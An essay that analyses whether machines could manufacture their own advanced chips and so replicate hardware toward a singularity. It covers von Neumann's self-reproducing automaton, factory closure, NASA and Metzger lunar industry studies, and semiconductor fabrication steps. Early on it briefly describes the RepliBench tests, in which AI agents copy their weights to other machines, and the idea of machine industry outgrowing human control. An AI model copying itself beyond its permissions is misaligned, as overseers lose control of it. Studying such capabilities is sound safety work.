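# Could machines make their own advanced chips? Self-replicating hardware and the singularity hypothesis

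## The claim, and von Neumann's scheme for a machine that copies itself

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that improvements in machines will one day speed up further improvements until people can no longer control or predict the change. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to use the word "singularity" in this sense. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word in the 1980s and 1990s. In the best-known version, the intelligence explosion, an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn, with each round faster than the last.

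In some versions of the singularity hypothesis, machines also build copies of themselves, including the chips they compute with, so that their number and total computing power grow without people. This is called hardware replication. It is a much larger step than copying a program, which any suitable computer can store, because each new chip has to be manufactured.

### Building machines and designing them

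Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, recently stated the physical version of the claim. Schlak (2026) reported his reasoning in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* on 30 July 2026. He argues that if robots learn to operate the machines and tools that until now only humans could control, they can build more of their own kind. They would then form a "civilization of machines" whose members replicate and optimise themselves. Schmidhuber regards self-improving hardware as "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence". Scaling here means improving AI by using more resources, above all computing power, and superintelligence means AI that solves virtually any kind of problem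 faster and better than people.

In his talk *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) said that much of modern AI rests on ideas from around 1990 that did little at the time because computers were too slow. By his figures, computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper over thirty years, and he expects another factor of a million over the next thirty if the trend holds. If cheap computing is what made the old ideas useful, machines that could make and improve their own computers would control the main driver of progress, which seems to be why hardware matters so much. In the same talk, he described a much more distant future in which AIs leave the Earth for the matter and energy of outer space and build "self-replicating robot factories" there.

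He also acknowledged that the first step was still far off in 2024. AI worked well "behind the screen", he said, but not at all well in the physical world. No robot could do what a twelve-year-old can with a football, or come to a house and repair the wiring. He expects robots to learn all of this eventually.

The older argument, by the statistician I. J. Good, is about designing machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Most of the paper then deals with what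 it takes to get there, and Good looked for the answer in the brain. The section headings cover meaning, recall, information retrieval and assemblies of brain cells, but not manufacture.

Good and Schmidhuber each take an activity that people currently do best, suppose a machine that does it at least as well, and point out that making machines is part of that activity. For Good the activity is thought, and for Schmidhuber it is handling tools. Good's loop can run for a while on existing computers, as long as the better designs are better programs. Once a better design needs a better chip, somebody has to make the chip, and Good's premises do not cover how that happens or how long it takes. Schmidhuber's argument does cover this step, but it relies on robots being able to operate "the machines and tools that humans can control", a very long list of which no single human controls more than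 a few items. A robot that can run a lathe can make gears and brackets for another robot. To make the other robot's computer, robots would have to learn, between them, every job involved in making chips and the equipment that produces them. Schmidhuber's argument, as *Der Spiegel* reported it, is about machines and tools in general and does not single out chips, the case where the generalisation is hardest to defend.

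### Chips, wafers and fabs

A chip is a thin piece of silicon, often about the size of a fingernail, that carries an electronic circuit. The working parts of the circuit are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. An advanced chip has tens of billions of them, with layers of fine metal wiring on top. Manufacturers make many chips side by side on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure crystalline silicon, usually 30 centimetres across for advanced chips. They build up the circuits in layers. For each layer, they add a film of material, print a pattern on it, and etch away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. At the end they cut the wafer into separate chips. The factory that takes wafers through these steps is called a fab. A wafer spends weeks or months there and goes through many hundreds of steps, in heavily filtered air because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit.

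### Four activities that look like self-copying

People may say of a machine in any of four quite different situations that it is "making itself".

Self-replication can mean copying software onto computers that already exist. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the program that runs them, and copying it means moving the file and starting the program. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures only this kind of self-replication. In one group of tasks, an AI agent has to install model weights and an agent script on other machines in a network, and the testers check whether the copy can then do the same task. This creates no new computers, so the supply of chips caps the number of copies that can run at once, although copying is very quick below that cap. *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's analysis of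 how fast robot-run industry could grow, argues that a company that has just trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas a company that has just perfected a humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of them.

An AI may also design chips. The product is again a file, a layout that specifies where each transistor and wire goes. Chip design is intellectual work in Good's sense, and an AI that became better at it than any engineer would satisfy his premise. But until a fab turned the layout into silicon, the AI could still run only on chips that people had already made.

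The claim that machines could make their own chips may refer to manufacturing. An automated fab that ran day and night with nobody inside would do this without replicating, just as a printing press prints books without making another press. The number of chips would grow by the same amount each day while the number of fabs stayed at one.

Or it may be copying the whole system that manufactures chips: the fab, every machine in it, the factories that make those machines, and the supply of materials for all of them. Growth compounds only in this case. If one such system can build a second, the two can build two more, and ten rounds of doubling give about a thousand. The physical version of the singularity hypothesis requires this kind of copying. Evidence about AI agents that spread across a network, or about AI that lays out circuits, is only indirectly relevant to it.

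### The scheme, step by step

Long before anyone could build such a system, von Neumann asked whether the idea of a self-copying machine made sense. There were two reasons to doubt it. First, machine tools are generally more complicated than the things they make, so machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation, though von Neumann thought this holds only below a certain level of complexity. Second, the machine would have to carry a plan of itself, which at first seems contradictory.

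Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, answered both with a design he had presented in a 1948 lecture. The machine sits in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float about, and he reckoned that about a dozen kinds of part are enough. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, described the reservoir as a lake with an unlimited supply of every part drifting at random on its surface. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, listed the parts as switches and delay elements for computing, an artificial muscle that moves things, a cutter, a welder, a rigid girder, and a sensor that can recognise each kind of part. The machine's memory is a zigzag of girders in which an extra girder at a corner stands for 1 and a bare corner stands for 0. To write a 1, the machine senses a girder floating past,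 picks it up and welds it on.

The machine itself has three working units and a description:

- A is a constructor. Given a description of any machine that consists of these parts, it collects the parts and assembles that machine.
- B is a copier. Given any description, it makes a second one with the same marks in the same order. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads one punched tape and punches an identical one.
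- C is a controller, which switches A and B on in turn.
- I<sub>D</sub> is a description of the three units together. Von Neumann wrote D for the three units, so D = A + B + C, and E for the complete machine, so E = D + I<sub>D</sub>.

The machine E then runs through the following cycle.

1. C switches on A. A reads I<sub>D</sub> as a set of instructions and builds a second D, with an empty slot where a description can go.
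2. C switches on B. B reads I<sub>D</sub> as a row of marks and makes a second I<sub>D</sub>.
3. C puts the new I<sub>D</sub> into the slot of the new D. The new machine is now D + I<sub>D</sub>, which is E.
4. C cuts the new machine loose, and it can start on a cycle of its own.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the whole field, puts the copying step before the building step. The order doesn't affect the outcome, because neither step changes the original description.

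A machine that builds a complete copy of itself needs a complete plan of itself, and this leads to an apparent contradiction. Because the plan is part of the machine, it seems that the plan must contain a plan of itself, which must contain a plan of that, and so on without end. Suppose a list of all the parts in D takes up n marks on the tape. If the tape also had to list its own parts, using at least one mark for each mark on it, its total length L would have to be at least n + L, which is impossible for any finite L because n is positive.

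Von Neumann's tape has length n because it describes D but not itself. B gives the new machine its tape by copying the original, which requires no description of the tape. An automated workshop could copy itself in the same way. It would have an assembly robot, a photocopier, a timer that runs them both, and a binder with drawings of these three machines but not of the binder itself. The robot builds the three machines from the drawings, the photocopier duplicates the pages, and the second workshop ends up with everything the first one had.

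So the machine uses the same marks twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy without regard to its meaning. Freitas and Merkle call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. Von Neumann explained that "no vicious circle is involved" because D is complete before anyone writes I<sub>D</sub>, and adding I<sub>D</sub> to D does not change D.

Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. In the comparison that Freitas and Merkle report, ribosomes, which assemble the cell's proteins, act as the constructor. The enzyme DNA polymerase acts as the copier, various molecules that switch genes on and off act as the controller, and the DNA is the description, which the cell both reads and duplicates. The match is loose in places. Von Neumann himself suspected that a gene holds general cues and not a full description of what it helps to build. Still,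 cells are physical objects that copy themselves, which is some reassurance that the scheme can work outside of theory.

In an extension that matters a good deal for chips, the description covers D plus some other device F. With this description, I<sub>D+F</sub>, each cycle produces a new replicator and an F, which can be anything that the available parts allow. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, calls a self-copier that is also a general manufacturing machine a maker-replicator, and traces the idea to von Neumann. He also noticed that an error in the part of the description about D is usually fatal to the line, while an error in the part about F leaves the machine able to copy itself but changes the by-product, and its descendants inherit the change. Later generations could therefore improve, although nothing in A, B or C designs a better F.

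### What the scheme proves and what it assumes

Burks wrote that von Neumann "posed and essentially solved" the problem of what logical organisation is sufficient for a machine to control itself so that it reproduces itself. The solution shows that self-copying involves no contradiction. It does not show that this organisation is necessary, and von Neumann did not think it was. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts that he considered bare self-copying trivial, since crystals do it, and that he was pursuing a harder goal, machines that could evolve into more complex ones.

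The floating-parts version never became fully rigorous. Exact rules for it would have to specify such things as how a muscle finds the girder it is supposed to grip, and Burks doubted that the answers would be worth the trouble. Von Neumann moved to a cleaner setting, an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states and changes in step with the others, according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He worked out most of a self-copying pattern in this grid before his death in 1957. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili showed that the logic works in full detail by publishing the first complete implementation, in a slightly modified grid with 32 states. The body of their machine took up 6,329 cells and its description took up 145,315, about 23 times as many.

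Von Neumann's constructor is usually called "universal", meaning that it can build any machine made of a given set of parts. It can therefore build itself only if it, too, is made entirely of those parts. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the researcher Barry McMullin that this is not trivial to ensure, and that von Neumann's choice of setting obscured the difficulty. McMullin adds that a machine doesn't need to be anywhere near universal just to copy itself. Both points apply to real factories. Whether a factory can copy itself depends on whether it can make everything in the factory, not on how many products it can make. Even one that makes ten thousand products cannot copy itself if it can't make one component of its own equipment.

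The larger assumption is that the lake holds an unlimited supply of finished, identical parts. Burks pointed out that these parts sit at a higher level than atoms and molecules, so the model can't be used to study the physics or chemistry of reproduction. The grid version assumes even more, because the machine can turn a blank cell into any element by sending it the right pulses. Von Neumann told an audience in 1949 that taking the parts as given throws out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

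Von Neumann's proof is sound, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts, which leaves out nearly all of the problem of making chips. His machine builds its computer by collecting switches that float on a lake and welding them together. To a first approximation, an advanced chip is tens of billions of switches connected by wires. A real replicator has no lake of parts, so it must either make its switches or import them, and making them by the billion on a piece of silicon is what a fab does.

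### Four separate claims

The idea that machines will copy their own hardware until they reach a singularity contains at least four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Replication is possible in principle. A machine can build a complete working copy of itself, given the parts.
2. Replication can include advanced chips. The system that copies itself can also make the processors it runs on, along with the equipment for making them.
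3. Replication can be fast. Its doubling time, the time the system needs to produce as much capacity as it already has, is short enough for machine industry to outgrow what people can follow or control.
4. Replication leads to human-level intelligence or beyond.

Von Neumann's scheme and the example of living cells make the first claim about as secure as such a claim can be. The second is a question about engineering and supply chains, which can't be settled by logic alone. The third could fail even if the second is true, since people could easily keep up with a system that took fifty years to double. The fourth is the least connected to the others. Good reached it through an argument about design that didn't involve hardware replication. Copying a machine produces a second one that can do what the first could, and getting from more machines to cleverer ones takes a further argument.

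## Closure: why the chip is the part replicators import

Von Neumann's machine finds every part it needs floating in its lake, but anyone planning a real replicator has to ask which parts it can make for itself. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and information that a replicating system can produce. Freitas and Merkle suggest a simple test, which is to imagine taking a factory and all its machines apart, down to the last screw. If the factory could not have made every piece, it can't copy itself without outside help.

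A replicator needs several kinds of closure at once. Materials closure means it can get every substance it is made of from its surroundings. Parts closure means it can turn those substances into every component of its machines and assemble them. Information closure means it can direct the whole process without outside instructions. It also needs enough energy, in the right forms. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a factory on a beach has plenty of silicon but may still be unable to make chips.

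Storing the information looks fairly easy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that a full description of a self-copying lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Acting on the information is harder, because a factory's controller has to detect problems such as a cracked casting and select a response. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible, but a virus only has to copy a file.

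Parts that a replicator has to import are called vitamins. The name is an analogy with people, who reproduce themselves but have to get vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own. Freitas and Merkle's examples are light parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A big enough system can do without vitamins. Freitas and Merkle quote the systems engineer George Friedman as observing that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" They also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where iron ore, coal and rubber went in at one end and finished cars came out at the other. River Rouge is a weaker example than it looks, because a replicator has to make every part of the factory, including presses, furnaces and gauges, a much longer list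 than the parts of a car.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team together at the University of Santa Clara to work out whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results, including a procedure for reaching closure. The designers check whether the factory can make each of its own components, and add a machine to make any that it can't. But the new machine may also have parts that the factory can't make, so the designers add more machines and check again.

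Whether this ever ends depends on r, the average number of further kinds of part the factory needs in order to make one more kind. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part. Equipping the factory to make them adds 1,000 × r kinds, equipping it to make those adds 1,000 × r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total settles at 1,000 / (1 − r), which is 2,000 kinds for r = 0.5 and 10,000 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows forever.

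Parts vary widely around the average. A steel bracket adds almost nothing to the list, because the factory already has tools that can cut and drill steel. A chip adds an industry's worth of equipment, very little of which is useful for making brackets. If the designers import the chip, r falls and the list becomes manageable, so a factory can quickly reach a high percentage of closure and then stop improving. The roboticist Alex Ellery likewise stresses in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that full closure covers every part of the factory and every tool for making those parts.

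Two NASA engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, argued that the list has to end. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite number of machines must be enough to make them. The argument is correct, but that number might be as large as the number of machines in all of world industry. Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

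Weight is another reason not to make chips, at least at first. Friedman pointed out that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, which in his view put microelectronics at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamins. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. If transport is the main cost, shipping the equipment makes sense only once the system needs more than the equipment's weight in chips.

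### NASA's 100-tonne seed

The NASA team's design starts with a 100-tonne set of machines called a seed. In Freitas and Zachary's account, the seed unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots pave the site with slabs of melted lunar soil, and others dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates it into useful elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, an assembly section turns the parts into machines, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power. The seed is supposed to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry, and partly because some of the equipment could not be made much smaller. For example, the smallest workable version of one chemical plant weighed about a tonne.

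The team measured materials closure by asking how much soil the factory has to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a chemical element n, this extraction ratio is

R<sub>n</sub> = O<sub>n</sub> / (E<sub>n</sub> × I<sub>n</sub>)

where O<sub>n</sub> is the element's share of the finished machinery, I<sub>n</sub> is its share of the soil, and E<sub>n</sub> is the fraction that the plant manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Suppose, for illustration, that the machinery is 30% iron and 1% copper. Soil from the dark lunar plains is 13.2% iron, so R for iron is 0.30 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 2.4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so R for copper is about 750 kilograms. If everything else is as plentiful as iron, a factory that processes 2.4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery already has 99% closure. To get the last 1%, it has to dig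 about 300 times as much.

The team's figures follow this pattern. For complete closure, a factory that used 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, and one that used the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984. Both passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be more economical to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth.

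This method counts elements by mass, which makes it a poor test of whether a factory can make chips. A chip is mostly silicon, which makes up 20.4% of the same soil, so judged by its ingredients it is one of the easiest things in the factory to supply.

To prove parts closure, meaning that the seed could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a list of every component. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix on the lunar manufacturing facility, says that such a list would take tens of thousands of hours to compile even for a simple system, and that a rigorous proof was beyond the study. The team guessed that an average part weighs 100 grams, which gives about a million parts. They then took a general list of machine parts, including bolts, shafts, springs, gaskets and hoses, and argued that four processes could make them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour,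 drawing fibres, and cutting with lasers.

There are no chips on that list. The appendix leaves electronics to a separate paper by Zachary and gives only an estimate for the plant that would make them, 7,000 kilograms and perhaps 20 kilowatts of power, based on a personal communication. The estimate may have seemed less optimistic in 1980, when a processor had tens of thousands of transistors rather than today's tens of billions. Still, the study's case for a self-copying factory is mostly about metal, rock and glass, and it offers little evidence for the plant that would make the chips, the hardest part.

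### How imports add up

Importing the last 1% sounds like a small concession. It is small for one copy, but it grows along with everything else.

Suppose a seed of mass M can make a fraction c of its own mass and has to import the rest. The first doubling adds M of new machinery, the second adds 2M, the third adds 4M, and after n doublings the system has added M × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1) in total. The imports are therefore

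(1 − c) × M × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)

For a 100-tonne seed with 99% closure, 20 doublings take 0.01 × 100 × 1,048,575 tonnes, or about 1.05 million tonnes of imports. The same sum for other levels of closure gives:

| Closure | Imports over 10 doublings | Imports over 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes |
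| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 105,000 tonnes |

An improvement in closure cuts imports by a fixed factor, but they still roughly double each time the number of machines doubles. Going from 99% to 99.9% closure, which may take years of engineering, cuts imports to a tenth, and a little over three more doublings cancel that gain.

This problem applies even to chips, which are light. Suppose the seed can make everything except 10 kilograms of chips, so its closure is 99.99%. After 20 doublings, the seed and its copies have needed nearly 10,500 tonnes of chips. A 30-centimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so this is the silicon in roughly 80 million wafers, even if none goes to waste. Half of the chips have to arrive during the last doubling.

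A robot that is 99.99% complete but lacks its processor doesn't work at all, whatever the chip's price, so the supply of chips limits growth. If the outside world can deliver s tonnes of vitamins a year, the system can add at most s / (1 − c) tonnes of machinery a year, however quickly its robots work. If that supply is fixed, so is the most the system can add each year, and it can't keep doubling at a steady pace. To do that, it needs suppliers that also double their output. If those suppliers are ordinary fabs with human staff, the machines can multiply no faster than people can build fabs. Better chips, or designs that need fewer of them, raise this limit but don't remove it.

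### Metzger's lunar industry

Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center planned around this problem in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). Their plan starts with equipment that cannot replicate. The first generation weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots controlled remotely from Earth, and a power station. It builds a second generation that is worse than the first, because the early lunar alloys are poor and the machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy to compensate. Later generations progress from something like eighteenth-century machinery to modern industry, with designs and some parts from Earth.

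| Generation | Control | Electronics | Target share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote control or people on site | Arrive inside finished machines | – |
| 2 | Remote control | Imports boxes of electronics | – |
| 2.5 | Remote control | Makes crude components, imports boxes of electronics | – |
| 3 | Remote control, with trials of autonomy | Makes circuit boards and simple components, imports chips | 90% |
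| 4 | Closely supervised autonomy | Builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers | 95% |
| 5 | Loosely supervised autonomy | Makes its own chips | 99% |
| 6 | Nearly full autonomy | Makes everything | 100% |

Metzger and colleagues modeled this in a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time from one generation to the next. In the slower of their two main cases, landing 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, landing 41 tonnes produces an industry of up to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots.

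Those landings stay so small because the chips are made on the Moon. By the paper's figures, electronics make up about 390 of the first generation's 7,700 kilograms, or 5%. At the same proportion, the 40,000-tonne industry would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, about fifty times the mass of everything that lands in the faster case. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chipmaking, the mass to launch grew exponentially, and they concluded that "the tiny computer chips alone" become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

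The model is much less informative about whether the Moon could make chips at all. It lists a mass, a power demand and a production rate for machines such as excavators and printers, but has no entry for a lithography machine or any other chipmaking tool. The third generation includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment for building dust-free laboratories, and later generations are scaled-up versions of the first. Metzger and colleagues entered the shares of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% into the spreadsheet as targets. So the model shows what would follow if a lunar industry could make its own chips by the fifth generation. That assumption rests on their forecast that, after a couple more decades of progress, building a lithography machine will be no harder for robots on the Moon than it is for people on Earth, who find it difficult.

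They relax the requirement in two ways. The first lunar chips can have far fewer transistors than the best chips from Earth, as long as engineers design the other machines to suit them. And if the industry misses its targets for electronics, it can grow more slowly to keep imports affordable, though this means accepting that imports limit its growth.

### A network instead of a self-replicator

Metzger and colleagues do not call their lunar industry a self-replicator, even though it eventually makes everything it needs. They define a self-replicator as a system that keeps all its parts together in one place and builds a complete new set somewhere else before the next cycle begins. They point out that no business or industry on Earth works this way. Animals and plants copy themselves, but each species depends on many others that reproduce on their own schedules. The lunar industry would likewise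 consist of specialised sites that supply one another. A single laboratory could make all the chips and send them wherever robots were being built.

The NASA team had partly anticipated this view. Freitas and Merkle report that it distinguished a single unit that builds a copy of itself from a factory of specialist machines that expands as a group, even though none of the machines can copy itself. Metzger's network spreads those specialists over many sites.

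If every copy of the seed needed its own fab, the seed could never be smaller than a fab and everything that supplies it. In a network, one fab can serve a thousand mines and workshops and expand when demand rises. But the network still has to contain at least one complete chip industry before it can stop importing chips, and that industry may be far larger than anything else in it. Closure also has to be judged across the whole network, because a single workshop could make 99% of its own equipment while the network still depended on people.

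### What real machines and near-term designs import

The machines that have come closest to copying themselves in practice relied heavily on imported parts, or "vitamins", a dependence that the label "self-replicating" often obscures. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. Its owner buys the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and screws, and assembles the printer by hand. RepRap has spread widely, but through people who order chips from ordinary suppliers.

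Also in 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University showed a small tower of four robotic cubes that could build a second tower in a few minutes. The machine did the assembly, which RepRap leaves to people. But each cube contained its own motor and microprocessor, and the researchers placed fresh cubes where the tower could reach them. It was a working version of von Neumann's lake, with chips already inside the floating parts. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, note that other robotic replicators have also assembled prefabricated parts.

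Borgue and Hein designed, on paper, a spacecraft that would mine asteroids and build partial copies of itself. They decided for each component whether the probe should bring it from Earth or make it. The probe would print its mechanical structures, connectors and antennas. It would bring its computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, power cables and the optics for any lasers. In their breakdown, 47 kilograms of the probe are replicable and 23 are not, which they round to 70% closure.

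Borgue and Hein think a probe could, in principle, make all of these things. But printers that can produce solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the probe itself, and the probe would have to copy those printers too. Bringing the difficult parts avoids this problem but limits the number of copies. Ten copies would need 230 kilograms of stored components, over three times the mass of one probe, and replication stops when the components run out. Borgue and Hein acknowledge this limit but still expect such probes to be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen.

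Ellery's lunar replicator might also receive electronic circuits, actuators and sensors from Earth at first, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*. He hopes to eventually replace the chips with vacuum tubes, which are simpler.

### A metallurgist's doubts

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering, thinks that discussions of replicators skip the hardest part. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on the space website Centauri Dreams, Marinko (2026) complains that they tend to reduce the whole of industry to a single sentence, in which the probe "mines local material and builds a copy".

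Marinko writes that digging up an asteroid is easier than concentrating its useful minerals, which industry on Earth does with the help of gravity, water and air that an asteroid can't offer. He also doubts that furnaces would be easy to replicate, because smelting metal requires a heat-resistant lining that must itself be made in a furnace. He knows of no study that has worked through this circular dependency in a closed system using actual process flowsheets, which show each step's inputs and outputs and where the outputs go next.

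On closure, he argues that the missing few per cent are "precisely the hardest items", among them semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is a problem, because on Earth it is nearly always a polymer from the petrochemical industry. A modern fab uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and shrinking it to fit a 100-tonne seed "may be the entire problem". An interstellar probe would also have to survive tens of thousands of years of radiation damage and slow decay before it could build anything.

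Marinko mistakenly writes that the NASA study assumed 90–96% closure. Freitas and Zachary attribute that range to other studies, of non-replicating space factories. If anything, the correction helps his case, because a factory that makes 96% of some product, such as a solar power station, may be able to make much less than 96% of itself.

Some of the more than twenty reader comments on the website weaken Marinko's points about raw materials. Several noted that asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel and plenty of carbon compounds, and one suggested making methane from carbon and water, then using ordinary chemistry from there. A rotating section of the probe could supply artificial gravity. The NASA team had also proposed answers to two of his questions in 1980. Furnaces could be lined with aluminium oxide, which the chemical plant would produce anyway, and wires could be wrapped in threads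 of spun basalt. Marinko objects that mineral insulation is brittle and hard to apply to fine conductors, but basalt might do for thicker cables.

Nobody in the discussion supplied a flowsheet, though one commenter saw no difficulty in drawing one for iron, silicon or plastics. Others argued that living things already replicate, or that a civilisation able to send such probes would have solved these problems. But Marinko already accepts that physics allows replication, and no organism copies itself by smelting metal or etching silicon. The most detailed reply on chips came from a commenter who seems to work in the industry, and he agreed with Marinko. He called semiconductor manufacturing by far the biggest hurdle and thought that replicators would need a better process than today's repeated depositing, patterning and etching. He added that the natural vacuum of space would help with some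 of the current steps.

Several of Marinko's difficulties disappear on Earth, which has gravity, water, air and an existing industry that sells furnace linings and insulated wire in bulk. An earthbound replicator could buy its vitamins, the parts it can't make itself, for a long time. But it would still depend on a human economy to supply them. To stop buying chips, it would have to take over production of the tens of thousands of inputs a fab needs, or find a way to need far fewer.

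## What it takes to make an advanced chip

Above all, a thinking replicator would need to copy AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use. Nvidia, the American company best known for accelerators, designs them but has no fab. It sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. The main chip in a large accelerator measures about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure.

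A chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses international borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Most of the survey's data come from 2019, but the basic sequence of steps is still the same.

### From quartz to a wafer

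The raw material is quartz, which is silicon dioxide. An electric furnace heats it with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 98 or 99% pure. This is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips. Chemical plants therefore convert it into a liquid compound of silicon, hydrogen and chlorine, distil it repeatedly, and recover solid silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion.

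The next plant melts this silicon in a quartz crucible at just over 1,400 °C. A machine dips a small starter crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up while turning it, so that atoms from the melt line up with the atoms already in the crystal. After a day or more, the result is a single crystal 30 centimetres across and up to about two metres long. Other machines slice the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick, then grind and polish them. The surface of a finished wafer can vary in height by only a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) over the area of one chip. Khan and colleagues note that making the smoothest and purest wafers takes considerable tacit know-how, meaning skill people have but haven't written down.

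### Layer by layer

The wafer then goes to the fab, where each of its dozens of layers goes through most of the following steps.

1. Deposition adds a thin film. In one method, gases react on the surface of the wafer and leave a solid behind. In another, a machine fires argon ions at a block of metal, and the atoms they knock loose settle on the wafer. Some films are only a few atoms thick, and they have to be even across all 30 centimetres.
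2. A spinning machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid.
3. A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto the resist, and a developer fluid washes away the exposed parts. In the finest layers, the new pattern has to line up with the ones below it to within about two nanometres, which is less than ten silicon atoms side by side.
4. Etching cuts the pattern into the film. Liquid chemicals are cheaper and do less damage, but they usually eat sideways as well as downwards, so fabs etch the smallest features with reactive gases.
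5. For some layers, an ion implanter shoots atoms of other elements, such as boron or phosphorus, into the silicon. These atoms, called dopants, control how well each region conducts, and the dose has to be right to within about 1%.
6. A rotating head presses the wafer against a pad wet with abrasive slurry until the surface is flat enough for the next exposure.
7. Inspection tools measure the films and line widths and search for defects. Khan and colleagues count these tools among the most essential and valuable after the lithography machines.

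The first rounds form the transistors in the silicon. Later rounds build the wiring above them, a dozen or more levels of metal with insulation in between. The wafer also needs frequent cleaning with extremely pure acids and water. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Materials*, an unsigned online guide, gives the purities in this industry in parts per trillion. One part per trillion is one drop in about twenty Olympic swimming pools.

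A wafer typically spends three months or more in an advanced fab, averaging roughly ten steps a day. Packaging and testing take additional weeks.

### Memory, packaging and test

Testers touch fine probes to each chip on the finished wafer to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A working processor needs very fast memory right beside it to become an accelerator. The memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, whose fabs use a different process. These companies stack several thin memory chips and connect them with copper columns that run through the silicon.

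TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to a circuit board. According to the Taiwanese journalist 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, TSMC already mass-produces packages whose wiring layer is 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and at least 98% of them work. The company plans to make packages 14 times that area, with up to 20 memory stacks, in 2028.

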